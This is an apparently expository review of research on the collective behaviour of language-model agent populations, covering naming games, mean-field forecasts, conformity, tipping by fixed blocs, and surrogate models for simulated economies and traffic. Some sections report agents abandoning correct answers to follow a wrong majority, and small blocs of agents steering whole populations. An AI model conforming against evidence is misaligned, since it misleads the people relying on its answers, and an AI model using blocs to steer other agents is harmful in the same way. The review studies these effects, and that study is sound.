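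A *fixed point* is a state that the equation leaves unchanged. The small game has two, one where everyone says A and one where everyone says B. A fixed point is stable if small changes to it shrink. When nearly everyone says B, da/dt is about −0.4a, so a few stray A's die out and agreement on B is stable. When nearly everyone says A, stray B's multiply at a rate of 0.4, so agreement on A is unstable.

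Flint and colleagues did the same for the full set of 1,365 memories. Here, the numbers corresponding to −0.4 and +0.4 are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes small changes around each fixed point. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both words are stable or only the word that groups favor is.

For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the preprint gives eigenvalues of −0.616 and −0.918, so agreement on either word is stable. The *basin of attraction* of a stable state is the set of starting points from which a group ends in that state. A large group of GPT-4o agents with empty memories starts in the basin of "African", but a group that already agreed on "White" would stay with "White". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that sufficiently large groups starting from the same conditions never reach the other word, even when it is stable.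 A developer who tests large groups only with empty memories will therefore never see agreement on "White".

### How large a group has to be

For this word pair, the mean-field model forecasts that "African" always wins. The actual share of wins depends on the number of GPT-4o agents:

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

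The forecast is wrong in about 40% of runs with three agents, 28% with ten and 2% with 100. This finite-size effect can mislead a developer who tests only small groups. Ten agents appear to have no settled convention, while 1,000 copies of the same agent choose the same word almost every time.

Every combination of model and word pair that reaches agreement becomes predictable above some number of agents, but this threshold varies widely. Two agents are enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while QwQ with "Black" and "White" needs about 10,000. Ying's theorem on mean-field errors requires a single stable state, so it can't give the threshold for a case like GPT-4o's, and analysts have to find it by simulation.

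Large groups of Llama agents never agree on "less" or "more", or on "old" or "young", although small groups can. The mean-field model easily explains the first case, since agreement on either word is unstable and a large group remains mixed. A small group can still agree on one word by chance.

The effect of group size persisted when Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, the length of memory and the randomness of the model's answers. It also appeared when agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, though the researchers have not fully tested whether reversals also appear in that case. In Quadir's announcement, the senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, recommends testing a range of group sizes instead of one. If a developer can store the probabilities in a table, these tests take little computation, and the rate equation can be used to find out what the largest groups will do.

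A mean-field condition for agreement can still be a poor guide to whether a group agrees in practice. In a version of the game by De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, a speaker proposes a word and a small language model accepts or refuses it. If it accepts, both agents forget all their other words. With two words in play, the mean-field condition for reaching agreement is

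3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

where π is the chance that a listener accepts a word it already knows and φ the chance that it accepts an unfamiliar one. At the lowest randomness setting, Microsoft's Phi-3 had a π of about 0.75 and a φ near zero, which easily satisfies the condition. Yet 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, because each had collected about 30 words. At the highest setting, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04. The condition then fails, but the agents agreed much sooner.

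### Why small groups decide by luck

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the role of luck with a model in which each agent has a probability of saying each word. A randomly chosen speaker draws a word from its own probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener moves toward it:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × word heard

The adaptation rate α is between 0 and 1. Suppose all agents are undecided between A and B, and α is 0.2. If the first speaker happens to say A, the listener's probability of saying A rises from 50% to 60%. That listener is now more likely to say A to others, who also treat the word they hear as evidence. These random draws accumulate until the whole group agrees on a word that nobody preferred at the start. If agents told each other their full probabilities instead of a single word, an undecided group would stay undecided.

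One such draw moves the group's average by a full percentage point if there are 10 agents, but by only 0.01 points if there are 1,000. A slight bias toward one word, by contrast, pushes in the same direction at every interaction. Tanaka's approximation for two words is

probability that the favored word wins ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of words per message and h is the strength of the bias. Bias begins to outweigh luck at a group size of about

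N_c ≈ α/(m|h|)

When the adaptation rate α is higher, a group has to be larger before a given bias decides the outcome. This is because the pull of the bias grows in proportion to α, but the variance from random draws grows with α². For example, a bias of h = 0.01 makes an undecided speaker say the favored word 50.25% of the time. With α = 0.2 and one word per message, N_c is 20, and the favored word wins 56% of the time with 5 agents, 73% with 20 and over 99% with 100. Doubling α to 0.4 raises N_c to 40.

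Tanaka tested the model on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using meaningless labels and groups of 2 to 32 agents. The number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts. In another test, GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 settled on different words in different runs, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". These results support the general mechanism more than the exact formula for N_c, because researchers can't set α or h directly in a language model.

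Flint and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well the formula applies to other games. If we estimate h/α from the 72% for ten GPT-4o agents, the formula implies that "African" should lose about one run in 13,000 with 100 agents. It lost about one in 53. This isn't a fair test of Tanaka's model, because the games differ in their rewards and in who learns from an interaction. But it suggests that developers should check the formula on the same task before using it to extrapolate from small groups to large ones.

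Tanaka also derives a smooth curve for how quickly a group moves toward agreement. The curve is only partly a mean-field model, because it treats every agent as a representative agent with the group's average probabilities. According to Tanaka, the curve overestimates the speed when α is small, because agents who disagree are more predictable than their average. If one agent says A 90% of the time and another says it 10% of the time, the average is 50%, even though each agent usually makes the same choice. When α is large, the curve underestimates the speed, because it smooths over the big jumps that listeners make.

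The first half of this account is doubtful. Disagreement also speeds up agreement, because a listener moves further when it hears from an agent unlike itself. In Tanaka's full formula for the expected change, with one word per message, this effect is about twice as large as the one that slows the group down. So on average the curve should be slightly too slow even for small α, and too slow by a factor of about two when α is 1. The simulations that fell below the curve may have done so by chance.

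### Networks, mixed groups and newer models

Flint and colleagues built each group from copies of one model, paired agents at random, and tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Later experiments have relaxed each of these restrictions, though not all in the same experiment.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the stored probabilities to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, but let agents meet only their neighbors in a network. In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. With random pairing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000.

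In this case, the original mean-field forecast was therefore less accurate for larger groups. The term xᵢxⱼ in the rate equation assumes that partners' memories are unrelated, but agents who keep meeting the same few partners develop related memories, however large the group is. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed under random pairing but always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues kept four partners per agent but reshuffled them before every interaction, the groups again never agreed.

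Random pairing becomes a better approximation as agents gain more partners, at least for the speed of agreement. When agents had four partners, QwQ groups took up to 12 times as long to agree as with random pairing. With 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was no more than 5%. A developer can often count an agent's partners from message logs.

In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues mixed three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. A typical group had eight agents of each model, and each agent began with a memory full of a meaningless label assigned to its model. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with only two models, the stronger model's label won 81% of the time for Claude 5 and 67% for GPT-5. When the three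 models were similar in size but came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to an even split.

Minegishi and colleagues think stronger models win because they repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so other labels have less influence on what they say. Whatever the reason, an analyst who averaged the three models into one would lose the information needed to forecast the winner. Minegishi and colleagues kept the three separate in a model where each label spreads according to its current share and the strength of the language model that introduced it. For Google's Gemma 4, this model's predicted changes in share per round had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes.

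Unequal influence also appears in a less artificial task. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups that mixed four models invented Korean words for new concepts. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of the 31 words that groups adopted. The agent that proposed the adopted word had spoken first in only 8 sessions, so speaking first does not explain their influence.

Agreement can also come from a detail of the experiment that all agents share. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of 24 agents choose among ten names. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and groups agreed quickly. When each agent got its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of eight models and became unreliable for the eighth. The shared order had acted like a common shock, pushing all agents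 toward the same names before they had influenced one another. Flint and colleagues avoided this by shuffling their two words.

The tests with newer models used small groups, and Passaro and colleagues' large groups used stored probabilities from older models, so neither shows how many copies of a current model it takes before the outcome becomes predictable. A developer could find this out for a simple choice by building a table of probabilities for its own model, then simulating groups of different sizes on the network in which its agents will work.

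## Language models that follow the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about its group from one partner at a time. If every agent can instead see all the others' choices, the group can get stuck on an option that its members individually lean against. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found this in groups of 50 language-model agents. A mean-field model with only two fitted parameters predicted when this could happen.

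The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from capitalism and socialism to pizza and pasta. At each step, the simulation picks an agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and prompts it to choose which of the two it supports. Agents have no memory and don't see their own last answer, and the prompt doesn't tell them to agree.

In one test, agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with sex classification, some groups settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all groups settled on sex classification. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups chose renewable energy from every starting split.

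De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. The term doesn't imply harm, since a group that leans toward pizza and settles on pasta counts.

### The response curve

Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to +1, when everyone holds A. De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often agents chose A at different values of m and fitted the curve

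probability of choosing A = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The number β measures the pull of the majority. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and at high β they nearly always side with the majority unless it is small. The number h is the model's own leaning, in the same units as m, so an agent is undecided when the majority against its leaning is exactly as large as h.

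For example, an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 chooses A 60% of the time when the other agents are evenly split. It is equally likely to choose A or B when 55% of them hold B, and it chooses A only 6% of the time when 90% hold B.

The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair well. Its shape stayed the same when De Marzo and colleagues changed the randomness of the models' answers, the group size (from 20 to 500) and the wording of the prompt. However, changing the wording shifted β and h enough that some pairs could allow a stuck state under one prompt but not another.

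### Where a group can settle

Score A as +1 and B as −1. The average score of agents choosing at a given m is then tanh[β(m + h)]. If this is above m, the group moves toward A, and if it is below m, the group moves toward B. The group stays where it is, apart from random fluctuations, when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this mean-field equation has three solutions:

| m | Share holding A | Stable? |
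| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 99% | Yes |
| −0.20 | 40% | No |
| −0.93 | 3.5% | Yes |

The unstable solution separates the two basins of attraction. If more than about 60% of the agents in a large group start with B, almost all of them end up with B, even though every agent leans toward A.

If the leaning toward A were stronger, the two negative solutions would be closer together. At some value of h they merge, and beyond it only the state near A remains. At the point of merging, the tanh curve just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is β(1 − m²), which gives m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation gives the boundary:

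|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a weaker leaning can get stuck against it, and a group with a stronger one cannot. If β is 1 or less, no group can get stuck.

| β | Boundary for \|h\| | How often an agent at the boundary follows its leaning when the others are evenly split |
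| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

The last column is a reason for concern if a developer tests agents only in neutral conditions. With β = 5, an agent may follow its leaning 997 times in 1,000 when the group is evenly split, but a group of such agents can still remain stuck on the side opposite that leaning.

### How often groups can get stuck

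More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B. The share was about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which De Marzo and colleagues call ChatGPT. They ran the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, so the figures may not apply to agents that reason before answering.

To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents against the group's leaning. The group generally stayed on the side where it started for pairs below the boundary, and returned to the side it leaned toward for pairs above it. Their plot shows that the boundary clearly separates the two kinds of pair, but they give no error rate.

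The percentages depend on which opinions the researchers listed, and the list contains near-duplicates, such as two versions of the right to die. The percentages also don't measure how likely a group is to get stuck, because something must first create a majority against the group's leaning.

### Blocs that leave a lasting change

De Marzo and colleagues created such majorities by adding agents that always gave the same answer. In one simulation on the gender pair, a bloc of 35 moved 50 regular Gemma agents to the opinion they leaned against, and the 50 stayed there after the bloc left. In a similar test on renewable energy, the regular agents returned to their original opinion even after a bloc of 225 left.

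This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. The agents have no memory, but each one sees the current majority, which past events helped create.

The *tipping point* is the bloc size at which the group's current state stops being stable. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the mean-field equation implies that a bloc holding B must be about 28% as large as the group to move it from A to B. The group remains on B after the bloc leaves, so an operator has to push it back. A bloc holding A can do this at only about 11% of the group's size, because the agents' own leaning toward A helps.

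Across models and opinion pairs, the average observed tipping points were close to the equation's predictions, although individual cases varied. For some pairs, a bloc less than 10% as large as the group was enough to tip it. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that in a naming game, the share of fixed agents needed to tip the population approaches the mean-field prediction as the population grows.

A shared mistake could have the same effect as a bloc. If a misleading web page briefly persuades 70% of a developer's agents, correcting the page may not change their answers, because by then each agent sees that most of the others give the wrong answer.

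### What a test of one agent leaves out

Suppose a developer repeatedly asks the agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 for its opinion, each time showing it a list of other agents split evenly between the two opinions. The agent chooses A 60% of the time. If the developer treats it as a representative agent for 10,000 copies, the forecast is that 6,000 will hold A. But in a group that size, either about 9,900 or about 350 agents would soon hold A. More tests with evenly split lists would make the 60% estimate more precise without correcting the forecast.

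The developer can find both states with the mean-field model. This method also relies on the answers of individual agents, but the developer varies the majority shown to the agent and so can estimate β as well as h. Solving the equation forward from an even split leads only to the state near A, so the developer must also try other starting points.

A population's state depends on its history, so the developer can't identify it from the two solutions alone, but could by counting the agents' current opinions. To predict the outcome for a population that has not started yet, the developer needs to know the starting opinions. In a small group, chance can also decide the outcome, as it did in the naming game.

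Any finite group would eventually, by chance, leave the state it is biased against, but this can take an extremely long time. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes a theorem about a related model in which agents follow the majority but are biased toward one option. If the bias is below a threshold, a majority for the other option very probably lasts for more rounds than any fixed power of the number of agents. Above the threshold, that majority disappears within a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the size of the group.

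### How large a group can agree

The earlier study *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used the same setup to find the largest group that can reach complete agreement. It covered ten models and randomly swapped meaningless labels to remove any leaning towards a particular label, so that only β mattered. The same curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

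A majority lasts only if β is above 1, and unanimity requires more. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still gives the other answer with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is N times that, which falls below one when

β > ½ ln N

With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time and will often reach unanimity by chance. A group of 1,000 has around 20 and practically never will. For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, which lowered the limit further:

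| Model | Largest group that can reach full agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 1,000 (the largest size tested) |

More capable models generally had higher limits. In one of the simulations, groups split into factions, but only because the researchers separated agents who still disagreed after ten rounds. A press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, misleadingly says that groups above the limit split into two factions that each stick to their decision. A group above its limit can also have a stable majority of 98%, so the limit offers little protection if the majority is doing something harmful.

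Newer models may conform just as much in large groups as in small ones. In the 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of up to 500. The majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly with group size, while the models' own leanings became weaker. Both changes make it easier for a group to get stuck. The two studies used different models and kinds of options, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

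### Agents that see only part of the group

In both studies, every agent saw the opinions of all the others. Most real agents would see only some of those opinions, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) shows that this can ruin a forecast. Its simulations use networks of 1,000 agents running the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent decides whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it follows have shared it.

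An agent shares a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts have. An analyst who measures the response in one large group, where every agent has 155 contacts, therefore gets a curve that doesn't apply to agents with five contacts. An analyst who applies this curve to the *fraction* of contacts who have shared will predict that every post sweeps through every network from the smallest start, while one who applies it to the *number* of contacts who have shared will predict that posts hardly spread at all.

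Baumann and Starnini then measured the response separately for agents with different numbers of contacts and put the results into a mean-field model. The model predicted the spread of the posts well, including the tipping points, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than forecast. Mean-field modeling worked on these networks once it accounted for agents' different numbers of contacts.

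Tipping points measured with full mixing, where any two agents can meet, can also make a population look safer than it is. Passaro and colleagues measured the share of fixed agents needed to overturn an established word in naming games with 10,000 agents. For Phi-4, the median was 26% to 29% with full mixing but only 10% to 13% when each agent kept the same four partners. Most of the other models were also easier to tip in networks. The main exception was Llama, for which replacing the word that groups favored took 24% with full mixing and 31% with four partners.

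Agents with few neighbors may also agree without influencing one another much. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed small models on a grid where each agent saw four neighbors and answered yes or no. The models' shared leaning toward one answer affected their responses far more than their neighbors did. At the lowest randomness setting, the fitted curve for Llama 3.1 8B implies that an agent whose neighbors all say no will still say yes about 94% of the time. The choice of words probably contributed to this, since the 2024 study found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no" and avoided using those labels for that reason.

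### Agents that differ

De Marzo and colleagues built each group from copies of one model. Suppose instead that half the agents have β = 1 and half have β = 3, all with the same leaning. Using the average β of 2 puts the boundary at a leaning of 0.27, but solving the mean-field equation with both types puts it at about 0.21. An analyst who used the average would wrongly conclude that groups with a leaning of 0.25 can get stuck.

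The model that Minegishi and colleagues fitted to mixed groups of Gemma 4 models has a stable state for each of the three labels. It predicts that when the labels start with equal shares, the largest language model's label will always win. That label won 78% of the runs rather than all of them, probably because the groups were small enough for chance to matter.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, varied both the agents and their connections. They simulated 9,600 communities, typically of 32 agents, and gave each agent its own persona or expertise. Agents exchanged short arguments for eight rounds, and each message was labeled as coming from a friendly or an unfriendly contact. The researchers then predicted each agent's next opinion, scored so that guessing gets 50%. A mean-field model in which agents responded to the whole community's average scored 54% to 74%. A model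 that included the network and gave friendly and unfriendly ties different strengths scored 75% to 86%.

Knowing the network helped only when the model also had a good rule for how agents respond to their contacts. When El and colleagues assumed that unfriendly messages push agents away as strongly as friendly ones attract them, the network model often did worse than the mean-field model. For Qwen3.5 9B on mathematics questions, the network model scored 51% and the mean-field model scored 74%.

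The better network model also scored 80% to 82% on groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, when El and colleagues reran a simulation with the same personas, question and network, the group often followed a different course. They therefore used the model to forecast how common each kind of outcome would be. These forecasts were off by an average of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

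### When the majority is wrong

Most of De Marzo and colleagues' opinion pairs have no correct answer, but models also follow majorities that are plainly wrong. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave models simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two lines matched a third. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models were always right when they answered alone. They began giving wrong answers when told that a group had done so, particularly if its members were supposedly scientists or judges.

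El and colleagues' results on mathematics questions are more encouraging. In all four models they tested at scale, communities that started with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than the reverse. The agents read one another's reasons as well as votes, and in the fitted model, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. An equation based only on how many agents hold each opinion omits this difference, so it may overstate how easily agents that exchange arguments get stuck on a wrong answer. On political statements, where no answer is correct, discussion moved majorities from left to right more often than from right to left.

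## Simulated societies of language models and their cheap substitutes

In the experiments on words and opinions, agents only chose among a few options. Other researchers put many language model agents in one simulated world, give them a job, savings or a car, and study what the population does. The language models make the agents' decisions, so the researchers don't write decision rules by hand. But large simulations are slow and expensive, so some researchers have gone back to simple rules and fitted them to the language models' decisions. Comparing the two versions shows which results depended on the agents' decisions.

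### An economy of 100 language models

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 US households for 20 years. Each household was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a name, age, job and wage. Every simulated month, the model received a prompt listing its household's earnings, spending and taxes, the changes in wages and prices, and the interest earned on savings. It returned two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how willing the household was to work that month and one for the share of its money it would spend. Once a quarter, the model also wrote a short reflection on the state of the economy.

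Fixed formulas governed the rest of the economy, which had no firms. Each working household produced 168 hours' worth of goods. Wages and prices rose by random amounts when households wanted to buy more than was in stock, and fell when they wanted less. The government taxed incomes at 2018 US rates and shared the revenue equally, and a bank reset the interest rate once a year.

Li and colleagues reported that two well-known regularities emerged in EconAgent. Unemployment and wage inflation had a correlation of −0.619, in line with the Phillips curve. Output growth and changes in unemployment had a correlation of −0.918, in line with Okun's law. Simulations whose households followed hand-written rules from earlier models produced a Phillips curve that sloped the wrong way, and their inflation sometimes exceeded 20%. EconAgent's inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year.

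When Li and colleagues also added a sentence about the national emergency of March 2020 to the prompts, simulated unemployment jumped. This is weak evidence that the model can forecast, because GPT-3.5's training data covered 2020.

### The same economy with twelve numbers

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt this economy and replaced the language model in each household with a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical rule fitted to a language model's decisions. The surrogate has one formula for work and one for spending, and each converts a weighted sum of six terms (a constant, three facts about the household, the interest rate and an economy-wide price signal) into a number between 0 and 1. To estimate the twelve weights, Itkin gave EconAgent's prompts to a DeepSeek model. Three thousand decisions cost $0.44 and six thousand cost $0.67.

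Itkin first checked which of EconAgent's results required any particular behavior. When households decided whether to work by tossing a coin, the Okun correlation was −0.998, even stronger than with language models. This happens because every worker produces the same amount. If the number of working households falls from 95 to 90, unemployment rises from 5% to 10% and output falls by 5.3%, regardless of why the households stopped working. Okun's law would hold in this economy with almost any agents, so it is not evidence that language models behave like people.

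The Phillips curve, by contrast, depends on what households decide, because wages in EconAgent respond to shortages of goods and not directly to employment. Itkin fitted one surrogate to a hand-written policy in which households work more when the price signal rises, and got a correlation of −0.57. A surrogate fitted to a policy without this response produced almost no correlation. Li and colleagues had attributed the Phillips curve to households spending less when unemployment is high, but in Itkin's version, changes in spending alone could produce a correlation no stronger than about −0.43.

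With surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's decisions, the result depended heavily on whether the prompt had asked the model to reason before answering:

| Phillips correlation with 100 households | Plain wording about inflation | Dramatic wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models with the reasoning prompt gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. Increasing the number of households from 20 to 500 also strengthened the correlation, from −0.29 to −0.86, in the version based on the hand-written policy. EconAgent's −0.619 is therefore specific to one model, one prompt and a population of 100, so a close match with the figure for a real country would mean little.

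### What each agent perceives

Itkin also asked when an analyst can skip simulating the households and put the average signal into the fitted rule. This is a mean-field forecast, and Itkin argues that its error depends chiefly on what each agent perceives:

| What agents see | Example | Error as the population grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signal for everyone | The inflation rate | Falls in proportion to 1/√N |
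| A signal for each community | A news feed for people with one interest | Levels off |
| Signals from neighbors | Word of mouth | Depends on the network, and can level off or grow |

If ten communities each receive their own distorted version of the news, the population's average contains only ten independent distortions, whether the population has 100 members or 100,000. Everyone in a community shares the same distortion, so adding communities reduces the error in the average, but enlarging the existing ones does not.

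The social-media simulation OASIS offers both a site-wide list of top posts, like Reddit's, and feeds tailored to each community. The error of Itkin's mean-field forecast almost vanished in large populations with the site-wide list, but not with the tailored feeds. A company could therefore make an accurate forecast inaccurate by changing its recommendation system, even if every agent stayed the same. The analyst can fix the forecast by modeling each community separately.

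De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that the majority's influence on most language models weakens as groups grow. Perception also explains this result. When Itkin told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion, instead of leaving it to read a long list, the majority's influence was equally strong in groups of all sizes. GPT-4o had been struggling to count, so an agent that perceives a large group more accurately may conform more.

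### Where more agents stop helping

Agents can also misread a shared signal in different ways. Suppose a household's willingness to work is 80% if it reads inflation correctly, 88% if it overestimates inflation, and 68% if it underestimates inflation by the same amount. If half the households overestimate and half underestimate, average willingness is 78%. The average reading is correct, so the mean-field forecast is 80%, which is 2 points too high. This is the same kind of bias as in the example of agents with unequal loads.

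As in that example, adding households reduces only the random scatter. Each household is 10 points from the true average of 78%, so the average of N households has a standard deviation of 10/√N points. Itkin calculates the population size at which scatter and bias are equal:

N* = v₁/m₁²

where v₁ is the variance of individual responses and m₁ is the bias. In the example, N* is 10²/2² = 25. With 25 households, scatter and bias are both 2 points. With 10,000, the scatter is 0.1 points and the bias is still 2.

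If the misreadings are small and have standard deviation σ, then approximately

N* = 4 × slope²/(curvature² × σ²)

where slope and curvature describe how average behavior responds to the signal. A straight response has no curvature, so its forecast keeps improving as the population grows.

The two formulas fitted to DeepSeek's decisions differ greatly in this respect. The work response flattens strongly, which gives a bias of 0.018 and an N* of about 29. The spending response is nearly straight, with an N* of about 25,000. A household's typical deviation is about 5 times the bias for work and about 160 times the bias for spending. A forecast for 10,000 agents would be barely more accurate than one for 1,000 if the agents' behavior resembled the work decision, but would still be more accurate if it resembled the spending decision.

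The developer can estimate N* from one agent's responses before running any population. If it also knows how agents misread the signal, it can remove the bias by averaging the responses to the different readings, which gives the correct 78% in the example.

### Predictions made before the tests

Itkin wrote down three predictions before testing them on contact networks not used to develop the method. All three held. The error shrank, leveled off or followed the shape of the network, depending on which agents could meet.

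Itkin then simulated households that followed the rule fitted to DeepSeek. Some populations received one common signal, others received signals distorted separately for each household, and others received signals distorted in the same way within each community. All five predictions held for spending, but two failed for work. Itkin had expected separate distortions to average out, but the error stayed at 0.018 as the number of households rose from 100 to 3,200. Increasing the number of communities from 5 to 80 should have reduced the error by a factor of 4, but reduced it by a factor of only 1.93.

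Itkin traced the first failure to the curvature of the work response only after seeing the result. Without further fitting, the same curvature implied that the second figure should be about 2.0, which is close to 1.93. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

In a later test with 13 sets of decisions by models from five companies, the main predictions held for every set except the one from OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini. Estimates of N* from the simulations ranged from about 140 to about 100,000, so each model needs its own estimate. The lowest came from the same DeepSeek decisions for which the formula gives 29, which suggests that the formula gives only a rough idea of the size of N*.

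All these tests call for caution, for two reasons. Itkin added the predictions and the results to the project's public records at the same time, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came first. The simulated households also followed the fitted rule, so the tests show when averaging works for such households, but not whether thousands of language models would behave like them.

A surrogate also models only the agents' decisions. In a simulation called TwinMarket, language models traded shares, and extreme price moves were more common than under a bell curve. Itkin's surrogate traders reproduced this only when each trade moved the price strongly, and the strength of that effect cannot be learned by questioning the traders. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language models, news of a party reached 13 residents. With Itkin's surrogates, it reached from 7 to 19, depending on how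 many acquaintances each resident had.

### Cars that never settle down

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-meter circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the same track with 22 cars, each driven by a copy of the language model GLM-4-Flash with the same instructions. Every half second, each copy read its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the last five seconds of both, then chose how much to speed up or slow down. A conventional controller stepped in to prevent collisions.

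The cars started evenly spaced at the same speed, and stop-and-go waves soon formed. Average speed was 5.4 meters per second, compared with 7.8 for identical cars that followed a standard traffic model. Qi and Guan then tried to produce the waves without language models:

| Cars on the track | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- |
| Language models | 2.12 |
| Language models with less random answers | 1.97 |
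| Standard model, identical cars | Under 0.001 |
| Standard model, fixed differences between cars | Under 0.001 |
| Standard model, half-second delay | Under 0.001 |
| Standard model, random accelerations | 0.16 |
| Standard model, random accelerations that persist briefly | 0.37 |
| Another traffic model, worst run | 0.04 |

In the version with fixed differences, some drivers kept a longer distance than others. Once each car reached its preferred gap, they all drove at the same speed. The language models never settled this way. Ten seconds into one run, three cars had nearly the same speed and gap. Two slowed by 0.1 meters per second, but the third, which had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5. In 18% of decision rounds in that run, at least two cars in similar situations adjusted their speed in opposite directions. These adjustments used up the space between cars until one had to brake hard,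 and the braking spread backward around the track.

No car was consistently faster or slower than the others across five runs. An analyst who gave each car its own fixed traits, as in many models of heterogeneity, would therefore have missed the cause of the waves.

In mixed traffic, a few cars driven by language models were enough to cause jams. When language models drove 4 of the 22 cars, traffic flowed freely in 7 of 10 runs, and when they drove 6, it jammed in all 10. With 5, it flowed freely in 5 of 11 runs and jammed in 6, and no run had an average speed between 7.53 and 7.88 meters per second. Chance determined which of the two outcomes occurred, as it does in small groups playing the naming game. With only 10 cars on the track, traffic flowed freely even when language models drove all of them. Traffic was also more stable with 44 cars on a track twice as long, so a small test can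 exaggerate the problem.

Qi and Guan conclude that they have found a new kind of instability. Their comparisons rule out the alternatives they tried, but they did not fit a surrogate that picks speed changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the car's situation. If cars driven by that surrogate also jammed, this randomness would be enough to explain the waves. The study also used only one model and one prompt, so the threshold of 5 cars may not apply to other models.

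### A written summary of the population

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model in each agent but replaces conversations between agents with a written summary of what the population is doing. The summary serves as the population's average state in a mean-field model. One language model updates the summary, and another uses it and a person's profile to write that person's next post. The new posts then go into the next summary.

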